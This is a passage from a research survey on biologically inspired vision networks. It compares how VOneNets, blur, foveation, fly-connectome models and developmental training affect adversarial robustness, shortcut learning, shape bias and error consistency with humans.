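These radii are small. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.32, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, changes each value by a fifth of one brightness step. An L∞ limit of 1/1020 allows an L2 norm of up to 0.38, and a limit of 4/255 allows up to 6.1. VOneNets kept most of their accuracy at 1/1020 and almost none at 4/255. The theorem does not cover VOneNets directly, because they add noise after their filters and use one noise draw instead of a vote over many. But the similar scale suggests that their noise works in much the same way, by masking small perturbations.

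The theorem holds for any network, so this protection doesn't require a simulated retina or cortex. Any classifier that stays accurate under Gaussian noise can have it, but the method lowers accuracy on clean images and requires many passes through the network per image.

### How noise changes a network's responses

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, examined what noise does inside VOneNets. They treated a layer's response to an image as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Because noise makes the response differ on every run, the point becomes a cloud of points. An attack moves this cloud, but if the clouds for the attacked and original images still overlap, later layers have little information to tell the two images apart.

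Suppose one unit responds to an image with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If an attack raises the mean to 11, an observer who sees a single response can guess whether an attack took place with at most 60% accuracy. If the attack raises the mean to 18, the highest possible accuracy is 98%.

Overlap in whole layers was measured by training linear classifiers to separate responses to clean and attacked versions of the same image. The classifiers often failed under weak attacks. Under stronger attacks, the two sets of responses separated and the networks' accuracy fell. This explains why VOneNets do well up to a certain perturbation size and then lose accuracy sharply.

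Adversarial training makes a network robust through a different mechanism from VOneResNet50's. The researchers made 50 attacked versions of each of 100 ImageNet pictures and measured how the spread of the responses changed from layer to layer. The spread stayed roughly constant in an adversarially trained ResNet50 but grew in VOneResNet50 and the plain ResNet50. Since both robust networks predict V1 responses well, this difference is another reason to doubt that resemblance to V1 is the common cause of their robustness.

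The biological form of the noise does not seem to matter either. VOneResNet50 performed about as well with constant-size Gaussian noise as with V1-like noise, which grows with the response. The amount of noise matters more. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, because the clouds of different categories also began to overlap. Accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level.

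The same approach worked for sound when Dapello and colleagues added noise to a simulated inner ear at the front of a network that recognises 793 spoken words. Training with noise made the network more robust even when they switched the noise off before the attack, and leaving it on helped further. Gradient masking by noise cannot explain the gain from training alone, because the attacked network had no noise. In the network with noise only in training, attacked sounds also produced a geometry like that of adversarial training. Noise thus appears both to train the later layers to tolerate small changes and to hide perturbations at test time.

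### Does discarding fine detail explain the rest?

Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of striped patterns, from broad stripes that carry its layout to narrow ones that carry fine detail. Spatial frequency is the number of stripe cycles across the image, which is at most 112 for an image 224 pixels wide. Standard networks use a lot of high-frequency detail, and much of the energy in perturbations computed against them is also at high frequencies. A front-end that blurs the image might therefore be robust simply because it removes high frequencies.

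The VOneBlock provides a partial test of whether blur explains the robustness. Its filters respond most strongly to frequencies of about 4 to 45 cycles per image, and only weakly to the finest detail. Yet without noise, VOneResNet50 was only 4 percentage points more accurate under attack than a plain ResNet50. Similarly, uniform blur alone gave almost no robustness in R-Blur's ablations.

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied this question in networks that learn directly from brain activity. In earlier work, researchers had trained ResNet-18s to classify 50 ImageNet categories while matching brain scans of people viewing pictures. Each network matched one of seven areas along the pathway from V1 to the regions that recognise objects. Networks matched to later areas were more robust to attack, but control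 networks matched to scrambled brain data did not show this benefit.

Some researchers reported that blurring the input improves robustness, which suggested that low frequencies matter. Others found that people recognise objects mainly through a narrow middle band of frequencies, the "human channel", and that networks relying on this band tend to be more robust. Ordinary blur leaves part of the human channel intact, so the earlier experiments could not separate the two explanations.

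Shao and colleagues attacked the brain-matched networks and measured how much of each perturbation's energy fell in each frequency band. They took a large share as a sign that the network relied on that band. They then trained new networks to rely on particular bands by scrambling the positions of the stripes at all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. The scrambled stripes kept their strength but no longer formed recognisable shapes.

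| Band, cycles per image | Correlation with robustness in brain-matched networks | Robustness after training towards the band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | Similar or slightly higher |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 | Not tested |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 | Lower |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 | Not tested |

Reliance on the human channel correlated almost perfectly with robustness, yet training networks to rely on it made them less robust. Training them to rely on both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. Training them to rely on low frequencies alone helped a little, although it changed their frequency use far more than brain matching had. These networks also showed little or no increase in similarity to the brain. Frequency use therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust.

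The test of the human channel is weaker because the paper's formula centres the preserved band at 4.5 octaves, or about 23 cycles per image, which is below the 28-to-56 band in the correlation analysis. The researchers do report that reliance rose in the intended range. They changed only the training images, so a fixed filter in the network might behave differently. Li and colleagues (a different group from the makers of LAION-C) had reported better robustness with a fixed blurring layer, but such a layer also changes the gradients that the attack uses, so the gain may partly reflect a weaker attack.

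Discarding detail explains more of the robustness to common corruptions. Baidya and colleagues' low-frequency V1 model and the retinal-fixations model both did much better than plain networks on blurred images.

### A fly's visual system under attack

The front-ends above copy general properties of the visual system. FlyNet instead copies the wiring of the motion-detecting part of the fruit fly's brain, using a map of its individual connections. It has 45,669 model neurons and 1.51 million connections, but only 734 trainable parameters, such as how fast each type of cell responds. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this wiring makes a network robust.

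In simulated videos, an object approached and either hit or missed the observer. A small classifier used FlyNet's motion-detecting cells to predict whether it would hit. The attacks altered the object's surface texture. One control network had the same cell types and dynamics as FlyNet but learned denser connections. A second was the first network pruned to the same number of connections as FlyNet. RAFT is a standard network for measuring motion. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over a range of perturbation sizes, and computation in GFLOPs.

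| Network | PGD, L2 | PGD, L∞ | Random noise on the texture | GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 37.9 | 56.9 | 98.9 | 0.186 |
| Learned wiring, pruned | 61.6 | 67.5 | 98.5 | 0.183 |
| Learned wiring, dense | 53.7 | 65.8 | 99.1 | 0.783 |
| Ordinary convolutional network, 2 frames | 38.5 | 59.2 | 93.1 | 78.8 |
| RAFT, 12 iterations | 76.6 | 79.3 | 98.6 | 27,402 |

FlyNet resisted random noise very well but adversarial attacks poorly, and both networks with learned wiring withstood attacks better. FlyNet's main advantage is that it needs little computation, but the pruned network needs equally little. The pruned network also has 1.5 million trainable parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wiring. The study trained only one network of each kind.

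Smoothing over time seems to explain part of FlyNet's resistance to corruptions. Its cells respond gradually, so disturbances that change from frame to frame partly cancel out. An ordinary convolutional network also became more robust to all the common corruptions when it received 5 or 10 frames instead of 2.

The attacks revealed one weakness that FlyNet shares with real flies. In the reverse-phi illusion, a moving pattern swaps light and dark between frames, and both flies and people see it move backwards. FlyNet's collision predictions dropped at each swap. Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that the attack textures reversed the same signal, a correlation between the brightness at one point and the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. A texture designed to reverse that correlation, with no access to the network, lowered the predicted probability of a collision to about 0.3.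 An accurate copy of a visual system may therefore be subject to the same illusions, which an attacker can exploit. The study did not test the textures on live flies.

### Where other defences stand

Adversarial training remains the main defence against attack, and it has improved considerably since the first VOneNets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained models come from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of images attacked within an L∞ limit of 8/255.

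*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the following percentage accuracies on ImageNet for four leading models. AutoAttack's perturbations had an L∞ limit of 4/255.

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 |

At the same limit, EVNet's accuracy was 3.0% under PGD, a weaker test. R-Blur's accuracy was 2% at half that limit. The biological designs used smaller networks, but EVNet's ResNet50 is not much smaller than ResNet-101. The designs that rely on noise compete with adversarial training only against perturbations well below the standard size.

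The front-ends' remaining advantage is that they reduce accuracy on clean images less than adversarial training does. Bunzel calculated that the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same architecture. The VOneBlock lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and the EVNet front-end by 5. But the largest adversarially trained models are now more accurate on clean images than a plain ResNet50, so anyone who can use a large network no longer has to accept low clean accuracy to get robustness.

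Networks that strongly resist attack still classify some images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two of the four models confidently chose different categories, then asked 60 people to choose between the two. Each model matched people's choices about half the time on the images made with it. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two models agrees with each choice, so this result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Better evidence of the gap comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

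## Do these designs reduce reliance on texture, background and other shortcuts?

A network can withstand noise and adversarial attacks and still recognise boats by the water around them, so distortion tests do not reveal which cues it uses. To find out, researchers add a cue that predicts the label, or remove one, and measure how accuracy changes. In these experiments, V1-like filters blocked cues made of fine detail, but they cannot block coarser ones. Cropping images to the object removes most of the background, but only if something locates the object first. Degrading the training images has raised shape bias almost to the human level, although a high shape-bias score does not guarantee that a network recognises shapes.

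### Planting a cue in the training images

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, gave each CIFAR-10 category a marker unrelated to the object. In one version, the marker was a single pixel with roughly the same position and colour throughout a category. In another, it was salt-and-pepper noise on 3% to 6% of the pixels, depending on the category. The third marker added a random amount to every pixel, averaging between −50 and 50 brightness steps depending on the category. The amount varied by only 4 steps either way within a picture, so this marker was mostly a change in overall brightness. They enlarged the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, so the single pixel was one of 50,176.

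They then tested the networks on new pictures with the right marker, another category's marker or no marker. A network that recognised the objects would do about equally well in all three tests. VGG-16 and ResNet-101 were almost perfect with the right marker and close to chance without one. When a picture had the wrong pixel or the wrong salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy was at or below chance, because the networks tended to name the marker's category.

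Training first on unaltered pictures did not prevent this. A VGG-16 trained on them reached nearly 90% accuracy, but after further training with the pixel added, its accuracy was 0% on pictures with the wrong pixel and close to chance on pictures without one. In another experiment, only three of the ten categories had the pixel. The network learned to recognise the other seven with nearly 90% accuracy but still identified those three by the pixel alone.

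Natural shortcuts are rarely this reliable. For example, some boats are on trailers rather than water. When 90% of the training pictures contained the pixel, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network that had never seen the pixel. Part of this drop in accuracy remained even when only 70% of the training pictures had the pixel. Weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting, made the drop larger.

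These results suggest that networks use whichever cue best predicts the label. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) reached a similar conclusion with synthetic images. The networks favoured features with a strong signal and little noise, whether these were shapes, textures or colours.

Malhotra and colleagues did not run the pixel experiment on people, though they note that people find the noise patterns hard to tell apart. A later study, *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), compared how people and networks learn in an unfamiliar visual environment. People concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even ones that predicted the category better. When several features were predictive, people learned only one of them. The study raises the possibility that people favour shape because of constraints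 in how they see and think, while networks do so only when it helps them classify their training data. A fixed front-end is also a constraint, but it can only weaken or remove cues, not make a network favour shape among those that remain.

### What fixed V1-like filters block

Malhotra and colleagues tested such a constraint by replacing the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 fixed Gabor filters. The filters had eight orientations, four phases and two degrees of elongation, but all the filters in a network had the same stripe width, between 3 and 8 pixels per cycle. This front-end is much simpler than the VOneBlock. It adds no noise, so any benefit must come from the filtering. The images were greyscale and kept at their original 32 by 32 pixels.

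The filters largely eliminated the effect of the single pixel. Once the filters' stripes were 4 or 5 pixels per cycle, accuracy was about the same whether images had the right pixel, the wrong pixel or no pixel. A single pixel has equal energy at all spatial frequencies, while a photograph has most of its energy at low ones. The pixel therefore stands out mainly at high frequencies, which these filters remove.

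The salt-and-pepper result looks similar but is weaker evidence, because this cue is less reliable in small pictures. If the ten noise rates are evenly spaced, neighbouring categories differ by about 167 altered pixels in a large picture, while chance variation within a category is about 40 to 50 pixels. In a small picture, neighbouring categories differ by only 3 or 4 pixels, and chance variation is 5 to 8. At this size, even an ordinary VGG-16 showed the full effect only after Malhotra and colleagues strengthened the noise.

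The brightness marker still affected the filtered network, though less than it affected ordinary ones. The marker is an even change in brightness, with no fine detail. Gabor filters respond to it only weakly, but the network may still learn to use that response if it reliably predicts the label.

The filters also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from about 95% to about 70%. Malhotra and colleagues interpret this as a sign that much of ordinary networks' accuracy comes from fine detail that people ignore. They acknowledge that the loss of colour and the single stripe width probably contributed. The experiment did not include a network given plain blurred pictures, and blurring alone might have reduced reliance on the pixel just as much.

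Malhotra and colleagues concede that a network would still use any predictive cue large enough to pass through the filters. Such cues include background, context and coarse textures. A Gabor filter performs the same operation at every position, so it passes on the waves around a boat as readily as the hull. Converting the images to greyscale, rather than filtering them, removed colour in their experiment, and the VOneBlock's filters read the colour channels directly. Inhibition between image patches is better suited to backgrounds because it can suppress whole regions, but it raised accuracy on water birds shown against land by only about 2 points.

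Removing fine detail can help a network recognise objects in a new style. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021, *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*) added fixed filter banks, including Gabor filters, to standard networks. This improved accuracy on test images unlike the training pictures by about 20% to 35% over networks that learned all their filters. The networks also tolerated more noise.

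Freeman (2026), in *Making neural networks more neural*, describes a similar result by Kang, Baek and Paik, who put fixed Gabor filters at the front of AlexNet. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. After training on photographs alone, the network recognised sketches well, while conventional networks did poorly. Other kinds of filter and Gabor filters that could change during training helped less. They also found that about 6 dimensions captured most of the variation in the first layer's responses, compared with about 9 in a conventional network. They argue that this simpler representation gives the network less opportunity to overfit to the style of its training images.

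A gain on a test with seven categories may not carry over to one with a thousand. Piper and colleagues' EVNets did better than a plain ResNet50 on drawings and cartoons that algorithms made from ImageNet photographs, but slightly worse on real sketches.

Kang and colleagues also tested which cue their network used. They emphasised the edges in some images, and cut up and shuffled others to destroy shape but keep texture. The Gabor network lost less accuracy than a conventional network on the edge images and more on the shuffled ones, as expected if it relied more on shape. Freeman considers the shuffled images a weak test of texture and suggests using materials such as bark, fur and cloth. Shuffled pieces can also keep recognisable parts, such as an elephant's ear.

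### Cropping to the object

Only a method that treats some parts of the image differently from others can remove the background. Mukherjee, Ravikumar and Roy (2026) do this in *From Clutter to Clarity* with FocL (Foveated Object-Centric Learning), which trains a classifier on crops instead of whole pictures. FocL starts from a box that annotators drew around the object, shifts the fixation point at random to imitate eye movements, and cuts out the region around that point. As in Luo and colleagues' work, the periphery disappears entirely, so the method is foveated only in that the crop follows the object.

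Mukherjee and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages networks to memorise difficult pictures by their backgrounds. With FocL, the average cumulative training loss per picture fell by about 65%. Among the 1% of pictures that depended most on memorisation, nearly all became easier to learn.

Annotated boxes are not available when a classifier is in use, so Mukherjee and colleagues paired FocL with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which proposes object regions. They report gains of about 7% on ImageNet and up to 8% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images. With crops from the annotated boxes, the gain on ImageNet was up to 11%. FocL also improved object detection on COCO by 3 to 4 points of average precision without training on COCO.

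The perturbation needed to change a prediction was about 62% larger on average, measured by the L2 norm. A workshop version of *From Clutter to Clarity* reports 61%, measured with PGD attacks on training pictures. Networks are usually more confident about pictures they trained on, so the improvement on new pictures may be smaller. A 62% increase is also modest for a network that starts with almost no robustness. VOneResNet50 gained far more and still failed at the standard perturbation size.

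The annotated box may explain most of FocL's benefit. It tells the network where the labelled object is, information that ordinary training does not provide and annotators have to supply. FocL reached higher accuracy with about 56% fewer training images, but each of those images needed a box. Two controls would help to separate the effects: a network trained on crops from random places, and an ordinary network tested on the same SAM regions. The second would be useful because cropping to the object helped Jérémie and colleagues' ordinary network at least as much as their foveated one.

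*Embodied vision for learning object representations* (2022) provides more direct evidence that the effect of foveation depends on where the fovea lands. In its simulations of a toddler's visual experience, foveation could make learned object representations worse, because a fovea that often lands on the background shows the network the background in detail instead of the object. Foveation improved recognition only when the simulated eye movements were small, so that most fixations landed on the object.

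Gaze could replace the annotated box. In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) simulated five months of human visual experience and trained a network on the area around the point of gaze. The network needs no labels because it learns similar representations for views close together in time. Objects near the centre of gaze tend to change slowly, so the learned representations emphasise them. But human gaze already favours objects, so it provides some of the same information as a box.

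Even a perfect crop leaves many shortcuts in place, including the object's own texture and colour and any predictive pixel on its surface. Accuracy on crops also does not measure how much a network depends on background when it receives a whole picture. Pasting the same objects onto new backgrounds would test this directly. Keeping a degraded periphery instead of removing it has not shown a broader benefit, since Deza and Konkle's texture-coded networks performed about as well as networks with an intact periphery when parts of a scene were hidden.

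### Changing the training images instead

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and degrade its training images. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) noted that people often see blurred images, in the periphery and whenever the eye has not yet focused, while training collections consist mostly of sharp photographs. They trained each of eight network designs in three ways. One version received only sharp images, and another mostly sharp images with occasional blur. The strong-blur version received five levels of blur equally often, from none to a standard deviation of 8 pixels, so four-fifths of its images were blurred.

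Strong blur shifted the networks' filters towards lower spatial frequencies and greatly increased shape bias, although it stayed below the human level. Occasional blur increased shape bias only slightly, but did so in all 16 categories. Jang and Tong also traced which parts of an image contributed most to the answer. For a bottle filled with a clock texture, an ordinary network relied on small patches scattered across the image, while a strong-blur network gave more weight to the bottle's cap. The cap is only part of the bottle, so this result does not show that the network used the whole outline.

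*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that networks trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred images tolerated blur nearly as well as people do, but their recognition of overall shape improved only slightly or not at all. The networks also showed no sign of combining coarse and fine information internally as the human visual cortex does.

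Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, modelled how vision matures with a "developmental visual diet" (DVD). Training starts with images that simulate a newborn's eyesight through blur, faded colour and reduced contrast sensitivity. The images then improve until they match a 25-year-old's eyesight. For an image 224 pixels wide, the blur has a standard deviation of about 9 pixels at 20/600 acuity and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.

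To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, DVD splits each image into striped components of different frequencies and deletes those weaker than a threshold T:

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest component, and β and λ are settings. C is contrast sensitivity at age t in months, on a scale from 0 to 1. If β is 0.0001, λ is 100 and C is 0 at birth, the method removes every component with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. If C has risen to 0.9 by 200 months, the threshold is 20 times lower. Lu and colleagues argue that strong components at low frequencies carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry mostly texture.

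The three DVD models are versions of a ResNet-50, chosen after trying different settings on a collection of 280,000 images. DVD-P favours accuracy, DVD-S favours shape bias, and DVD-B is a compromise between the two. The table compares their shape bias with that of ordinarily trained models and people, and includes results from Ecoset, which has 1.5 million images.

| Network or observer | Shape bias, 280,000 images | Shape bias, Ecoset |
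|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| DVD-P | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| DVD-B | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DVD-S | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Adults | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On Ecoset, DVD-P was also more accurate than the ordinary network (65.0% against 63.0%), so a large rise in shape bias need not lower accuracy. DVD-B, however, was 4.3 points less accurate. Lu and colleagues chose the three versions partly by their shape bias, so the first column favours DVD. They reused the settings on Ecoset without further tuning, so the similar scores there are better evidence, although they come from the same test images.

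Contrast mattered more than blur. Shape bias was 0.73 with the contrast component alone, 0.41 with blur alone, 0.44 with blur and colour, and 0.85 with all three. Each figure comes from one network. The weak effect of blur seems to conflict with Jang and Tong's result, but their strong-blur networks received heavily blurred images throughout training. In DVD, blur fades sooner than the contrast limit because acuity matures faster than contrast sensitivity, so comparing blur with contrast doesn't separate the kind of degradation from how long it lasts.

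Lu and colleagues also trained a network on the same degradations in random order. Its shape bias was lower than that of the network trained in the developmental order, especially in the middle and later parts of training, so random degradation does not explain the whole effect. The less encouraging study of blur found little benefit from moving from blurred to sharp images, perhaps because it varied only blur.

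### What does shape bias measure?

Shape bias ignores answers that match neither cue, so it can rise when a network stops using texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. The network in the earlier example gave 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers, for a shape bias of 25%. If training on degraded images changed 500 of the texture answers to answers that match neither cue, shape bias would rise to 200/300, or 67%. Something similar may have happened when Piper and colleagues removed the P cells from an EVNet, which raised shape bias but made the network much less accurate.

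Lu and colleagues checked for this with IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 images in which the elements of a natural scene form an unrelated shape. Shape recall measures how often a network's answer matches the hidden shape, and scene recall measures how often it matches the scene. The table shows these scores, in per cent, beside the Ecoset shape-bias scores. The DVD-S network tested on IllusionBench was trained on ImageNet, so the columns do not all describe the same networks.

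| Training | Shape bias | Shape recall | Scene recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 8.7 | About 60 |
| DVD-P | 0.70 | 16.4 | 46.3 |
| DVD-S | 0.90 | 36.2 | 20.1 |

Shape recall was four times as high with DVD-S as with ordinary training, which suggests that DVD does more than suppress texture. But scene recall fell by about 40 points while shape recall rose by about 28, so some of the lost scene answers became other kinds of error. DVD-S also missed nearly two-thirds of the hidden shapes, despite a shape bias close to the human level. DVD-P, with a shape bias of 0.70, did no better at finding them than CLIP-RN50 (16.7%), a network trained on images and their captions without developmental stages.

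A ResNet-50 trained on images whose textures had been altered by style transfer, the method Geirhos and colleagues used to raise shape bias, had a shape recall of only 14.3%. Its internal responses still grouped the IllusionBench images by scene. Lu and colleagues conclude that a high score on the cue-conflict test does not necessarily mean that a network processes shape.

The shape-bias score also depends on how the test presents the choice. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) used a format from research on children, which compares a reference picture with a shape match and a texture match on a plain background. Networks that favoured texture in the cue-conflict test favoured shape in this one. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights did so, perhaps because the reference and its shape match covered the same pixels. When the shapes no longer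 lined up, the random network fell to about chance, while trained networks still preferred shape. Shape bias was also higher for smaller objects, reaching 90% to 100% in all networks when the shapes were a fifth of their original size.

An ordinary network that classifies images by texture may still be able to learn shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, and found that they learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Islam, Kowal and colleagues add in *Shape or Texture* that the usual tests measure only a network's final answer. Its inner layers may represent shape information that its last layer does not use.

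The cue-conflict test also forces a choice between shape and texture that ordinary photographs rarely require. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time and measured how much people and networks depended on each. They concluded that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture. A network can follow texture when the cues conflict and still depend heavily on shape when they agree, so a front-end that raises the cue-conflict score may barely change how the network recognises ordinary pictures.

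## Do the models make the mistakes that people make?

The best networks now match or beat people's accuracy on most kinds of distorted image, but the images they get wrong still differ from the ones people get wrong. Larger training sets have made some networks' errors slightly more like people's, and a simple blur filter has had a clearer effect. None of the 52 networks in the main comparison had a simulated V1 or a fovea, so most of the evidence on those designs is indirect.

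### The first picture-by-picture comparisons

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020 and applied it to 16 standard convolutional networks and to CORnet-S, a recurrent network whose layers correspond to areas of the primate visual cortex. CORnet-S had the best Brain-Score results of its time. The table gives kappa on the 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, which ten people had classified.

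| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| Person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| Person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| Person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S's errors matched people's no better than ResNet-50's did, and the two networks failed on largely the same pictures. Any two people's errors matched each other more closely than CORnet-S's matched any person's. Across networks, Brain-Score results were at most weakly related to error consistency.

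Accuracy explains part of the gap. On cue-conflict pictures, the shape counts as the right answer, so a network that follows texture makes many more errors than people do, and a large difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can be. The limit was higher for silhouettes, where people averaged 75% and networks 54%, which allows a kappa of up to 0.56. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed better with people on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict pictures or line drawings. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks agreed less with people, although only two people had classified those.

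*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* interprets kappa by imagining a network that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and succeeds or fails independently on the rest. If the network and the person are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied, so a kappa of 0.33 corresponds to copying on a third of the pictures.

### More networks and larger training sets

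*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, noise, low contrast and rotation. The people gave 85,120 answers in total, and several people classified each picture, which is necessary for comparing answers picture by picture. The networks differed in architecture, training method and number of training images.

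The table shows a selection. The figures for people come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which used the same benchmark. SWSL and Noisy Student are training methods that add huge numbers of loosely or automatically labelled pictures, and CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions.

| Observer | Training images | Accuracy (%) | Kappa with people |
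|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 72 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.21 |
| Large vision transformer | 1 million | 70.6 | 0.22 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-101, BiT-M | 14 million | 67.2 | 0.25 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.28 |

Noisy Student was 11 points more accurate than people, but its errors were less like theirs than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across all 52 networks, Geirhos and colleagues found a significant but uneven benefit from larger training sets. For example, training on 940 million images raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 12 points but barely raised its kappa.

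The benefit also depended on the type of picture. The more accurate networks made more human-like errors on sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures, where people were more accurate than the networks. This is partly a mathematical effect, because a smaller accuracy gap raises the maximum possible kappa. On the other 12 sets, more robust networks did not make more human-like errors.

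On line drawings, training data influenced the errors more than architecture did. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different architectures but the same training images, had a kappa of 0.68. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, had a kappa of only 0.10. On silhouettes, the two kappas were nearly equal (0.71 and 0.67).

Strongly constraining a network's input can also change its errors. On silhouettes, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.68 with a small vision transformer but 0.14 with BagNet-9, which uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. A fixed front-end also constrains the input, so it could plausibly change which pictures a network gets wrong. The new errors may not be closer to people's, though, and people are not limited to small patches as BagNet-9 is.

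Adversarial training, the main alternative to the V1-like front-ends, brought a small improvement. Kappa rose steadily from 0.18 for a ResNet-50 trained without perturbations to 0.24 for the two trained with the strongest ones, while accuracy on the 17 sets fell from 54.5% to 50.1% at the highest strength. However, another ordinary ResNet-50 in the same comparison scored 0.21, so the difference between two ordinary versions of the network was about half as large as the gain from adversarial training.

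Measuring the effect of a front-end would take a lot of human data. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, the 95% confidence interval for the error consistency of a single pair of observers is still about 0.2 wide after 400 pictures. The paper recommends at least 1,000 pictures, with accuracies near 75%. Brain-Score ranks networks by their error consistency with people, but the uncertainty is so large that any of the top ten could be in second place. The finding that people agree with one another more than networks agree with them still holds in this reanalysis.

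The benchmark is poorly suited to foveated networks. People looked at the centre of a picture 3 degrees wide for 200 milliseconds, so its left and right edges were only 1.5 degrees from the point of gaze. Their errors therefore provide little evidence about crowding or the loss of detail farther out, which a simulated periphery is supposed to reproduce.

### A blur filter as a front-end

The clearest improvement in error consistency comes from a front-end far simpler than the VOneBlock. Before Wolff and colleagues' work, the model with the most human-like errors on the benchmark was Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier. Those researchers suggested that Imagen's errors might be human-like because it had learned to generate pictures, which would have supported theories that the brain also recognises objects with an internal generative model. Wolff and colleagues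 noticed that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail.

To test whether this was enough, they blurred or shrank the test pictures for OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on about 2 billion images, without retraining it. The blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. The people in the comparison saw the pictures without the added blur.

| Observer | Accuracy (%) | Shape bias | Kappa with people |
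|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| OpenCLIP | 78 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 71 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, input shrunk to 64 pixels | 75 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred input | 72 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

Blur reduced the gap in kappa between OpenCLIP and people from 0.15 to 0.06 and raised the model's shape bias to the human level, but stronger blur lowered kappa again. Most of the other networks tested, including ordinary ResNets, also made more human-like errors with some blur.

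Wolff and colleagues explain the result by human contrast sensitivity, which describes how faint a striped pattern can be at each stripe width before people stop seeing it. When a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, people lose much of the finest detail, and a blur of about 2.5 pixels removes roughly the same detail. Filtering the images with the measured human sensitivity curve instead gave a kappa of 0.365. This is better evidence for their explanation than the 0.37 from the best blur, because they chose that blur by trying different strengths on the benchmark, whereas the sensitivity curve came from separate experiments published in 1979.

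Some of the gain may come from lower accuracy. Blur lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average, and kappa can reach its highest values when two observers are equally accurate. Equal accuracy is not enough by itself, since Imagen's accuracy was 71% and its kappa was only 0.31. A control that lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by the same amount without removing fine detail would show how much the match in accuracy contributes.

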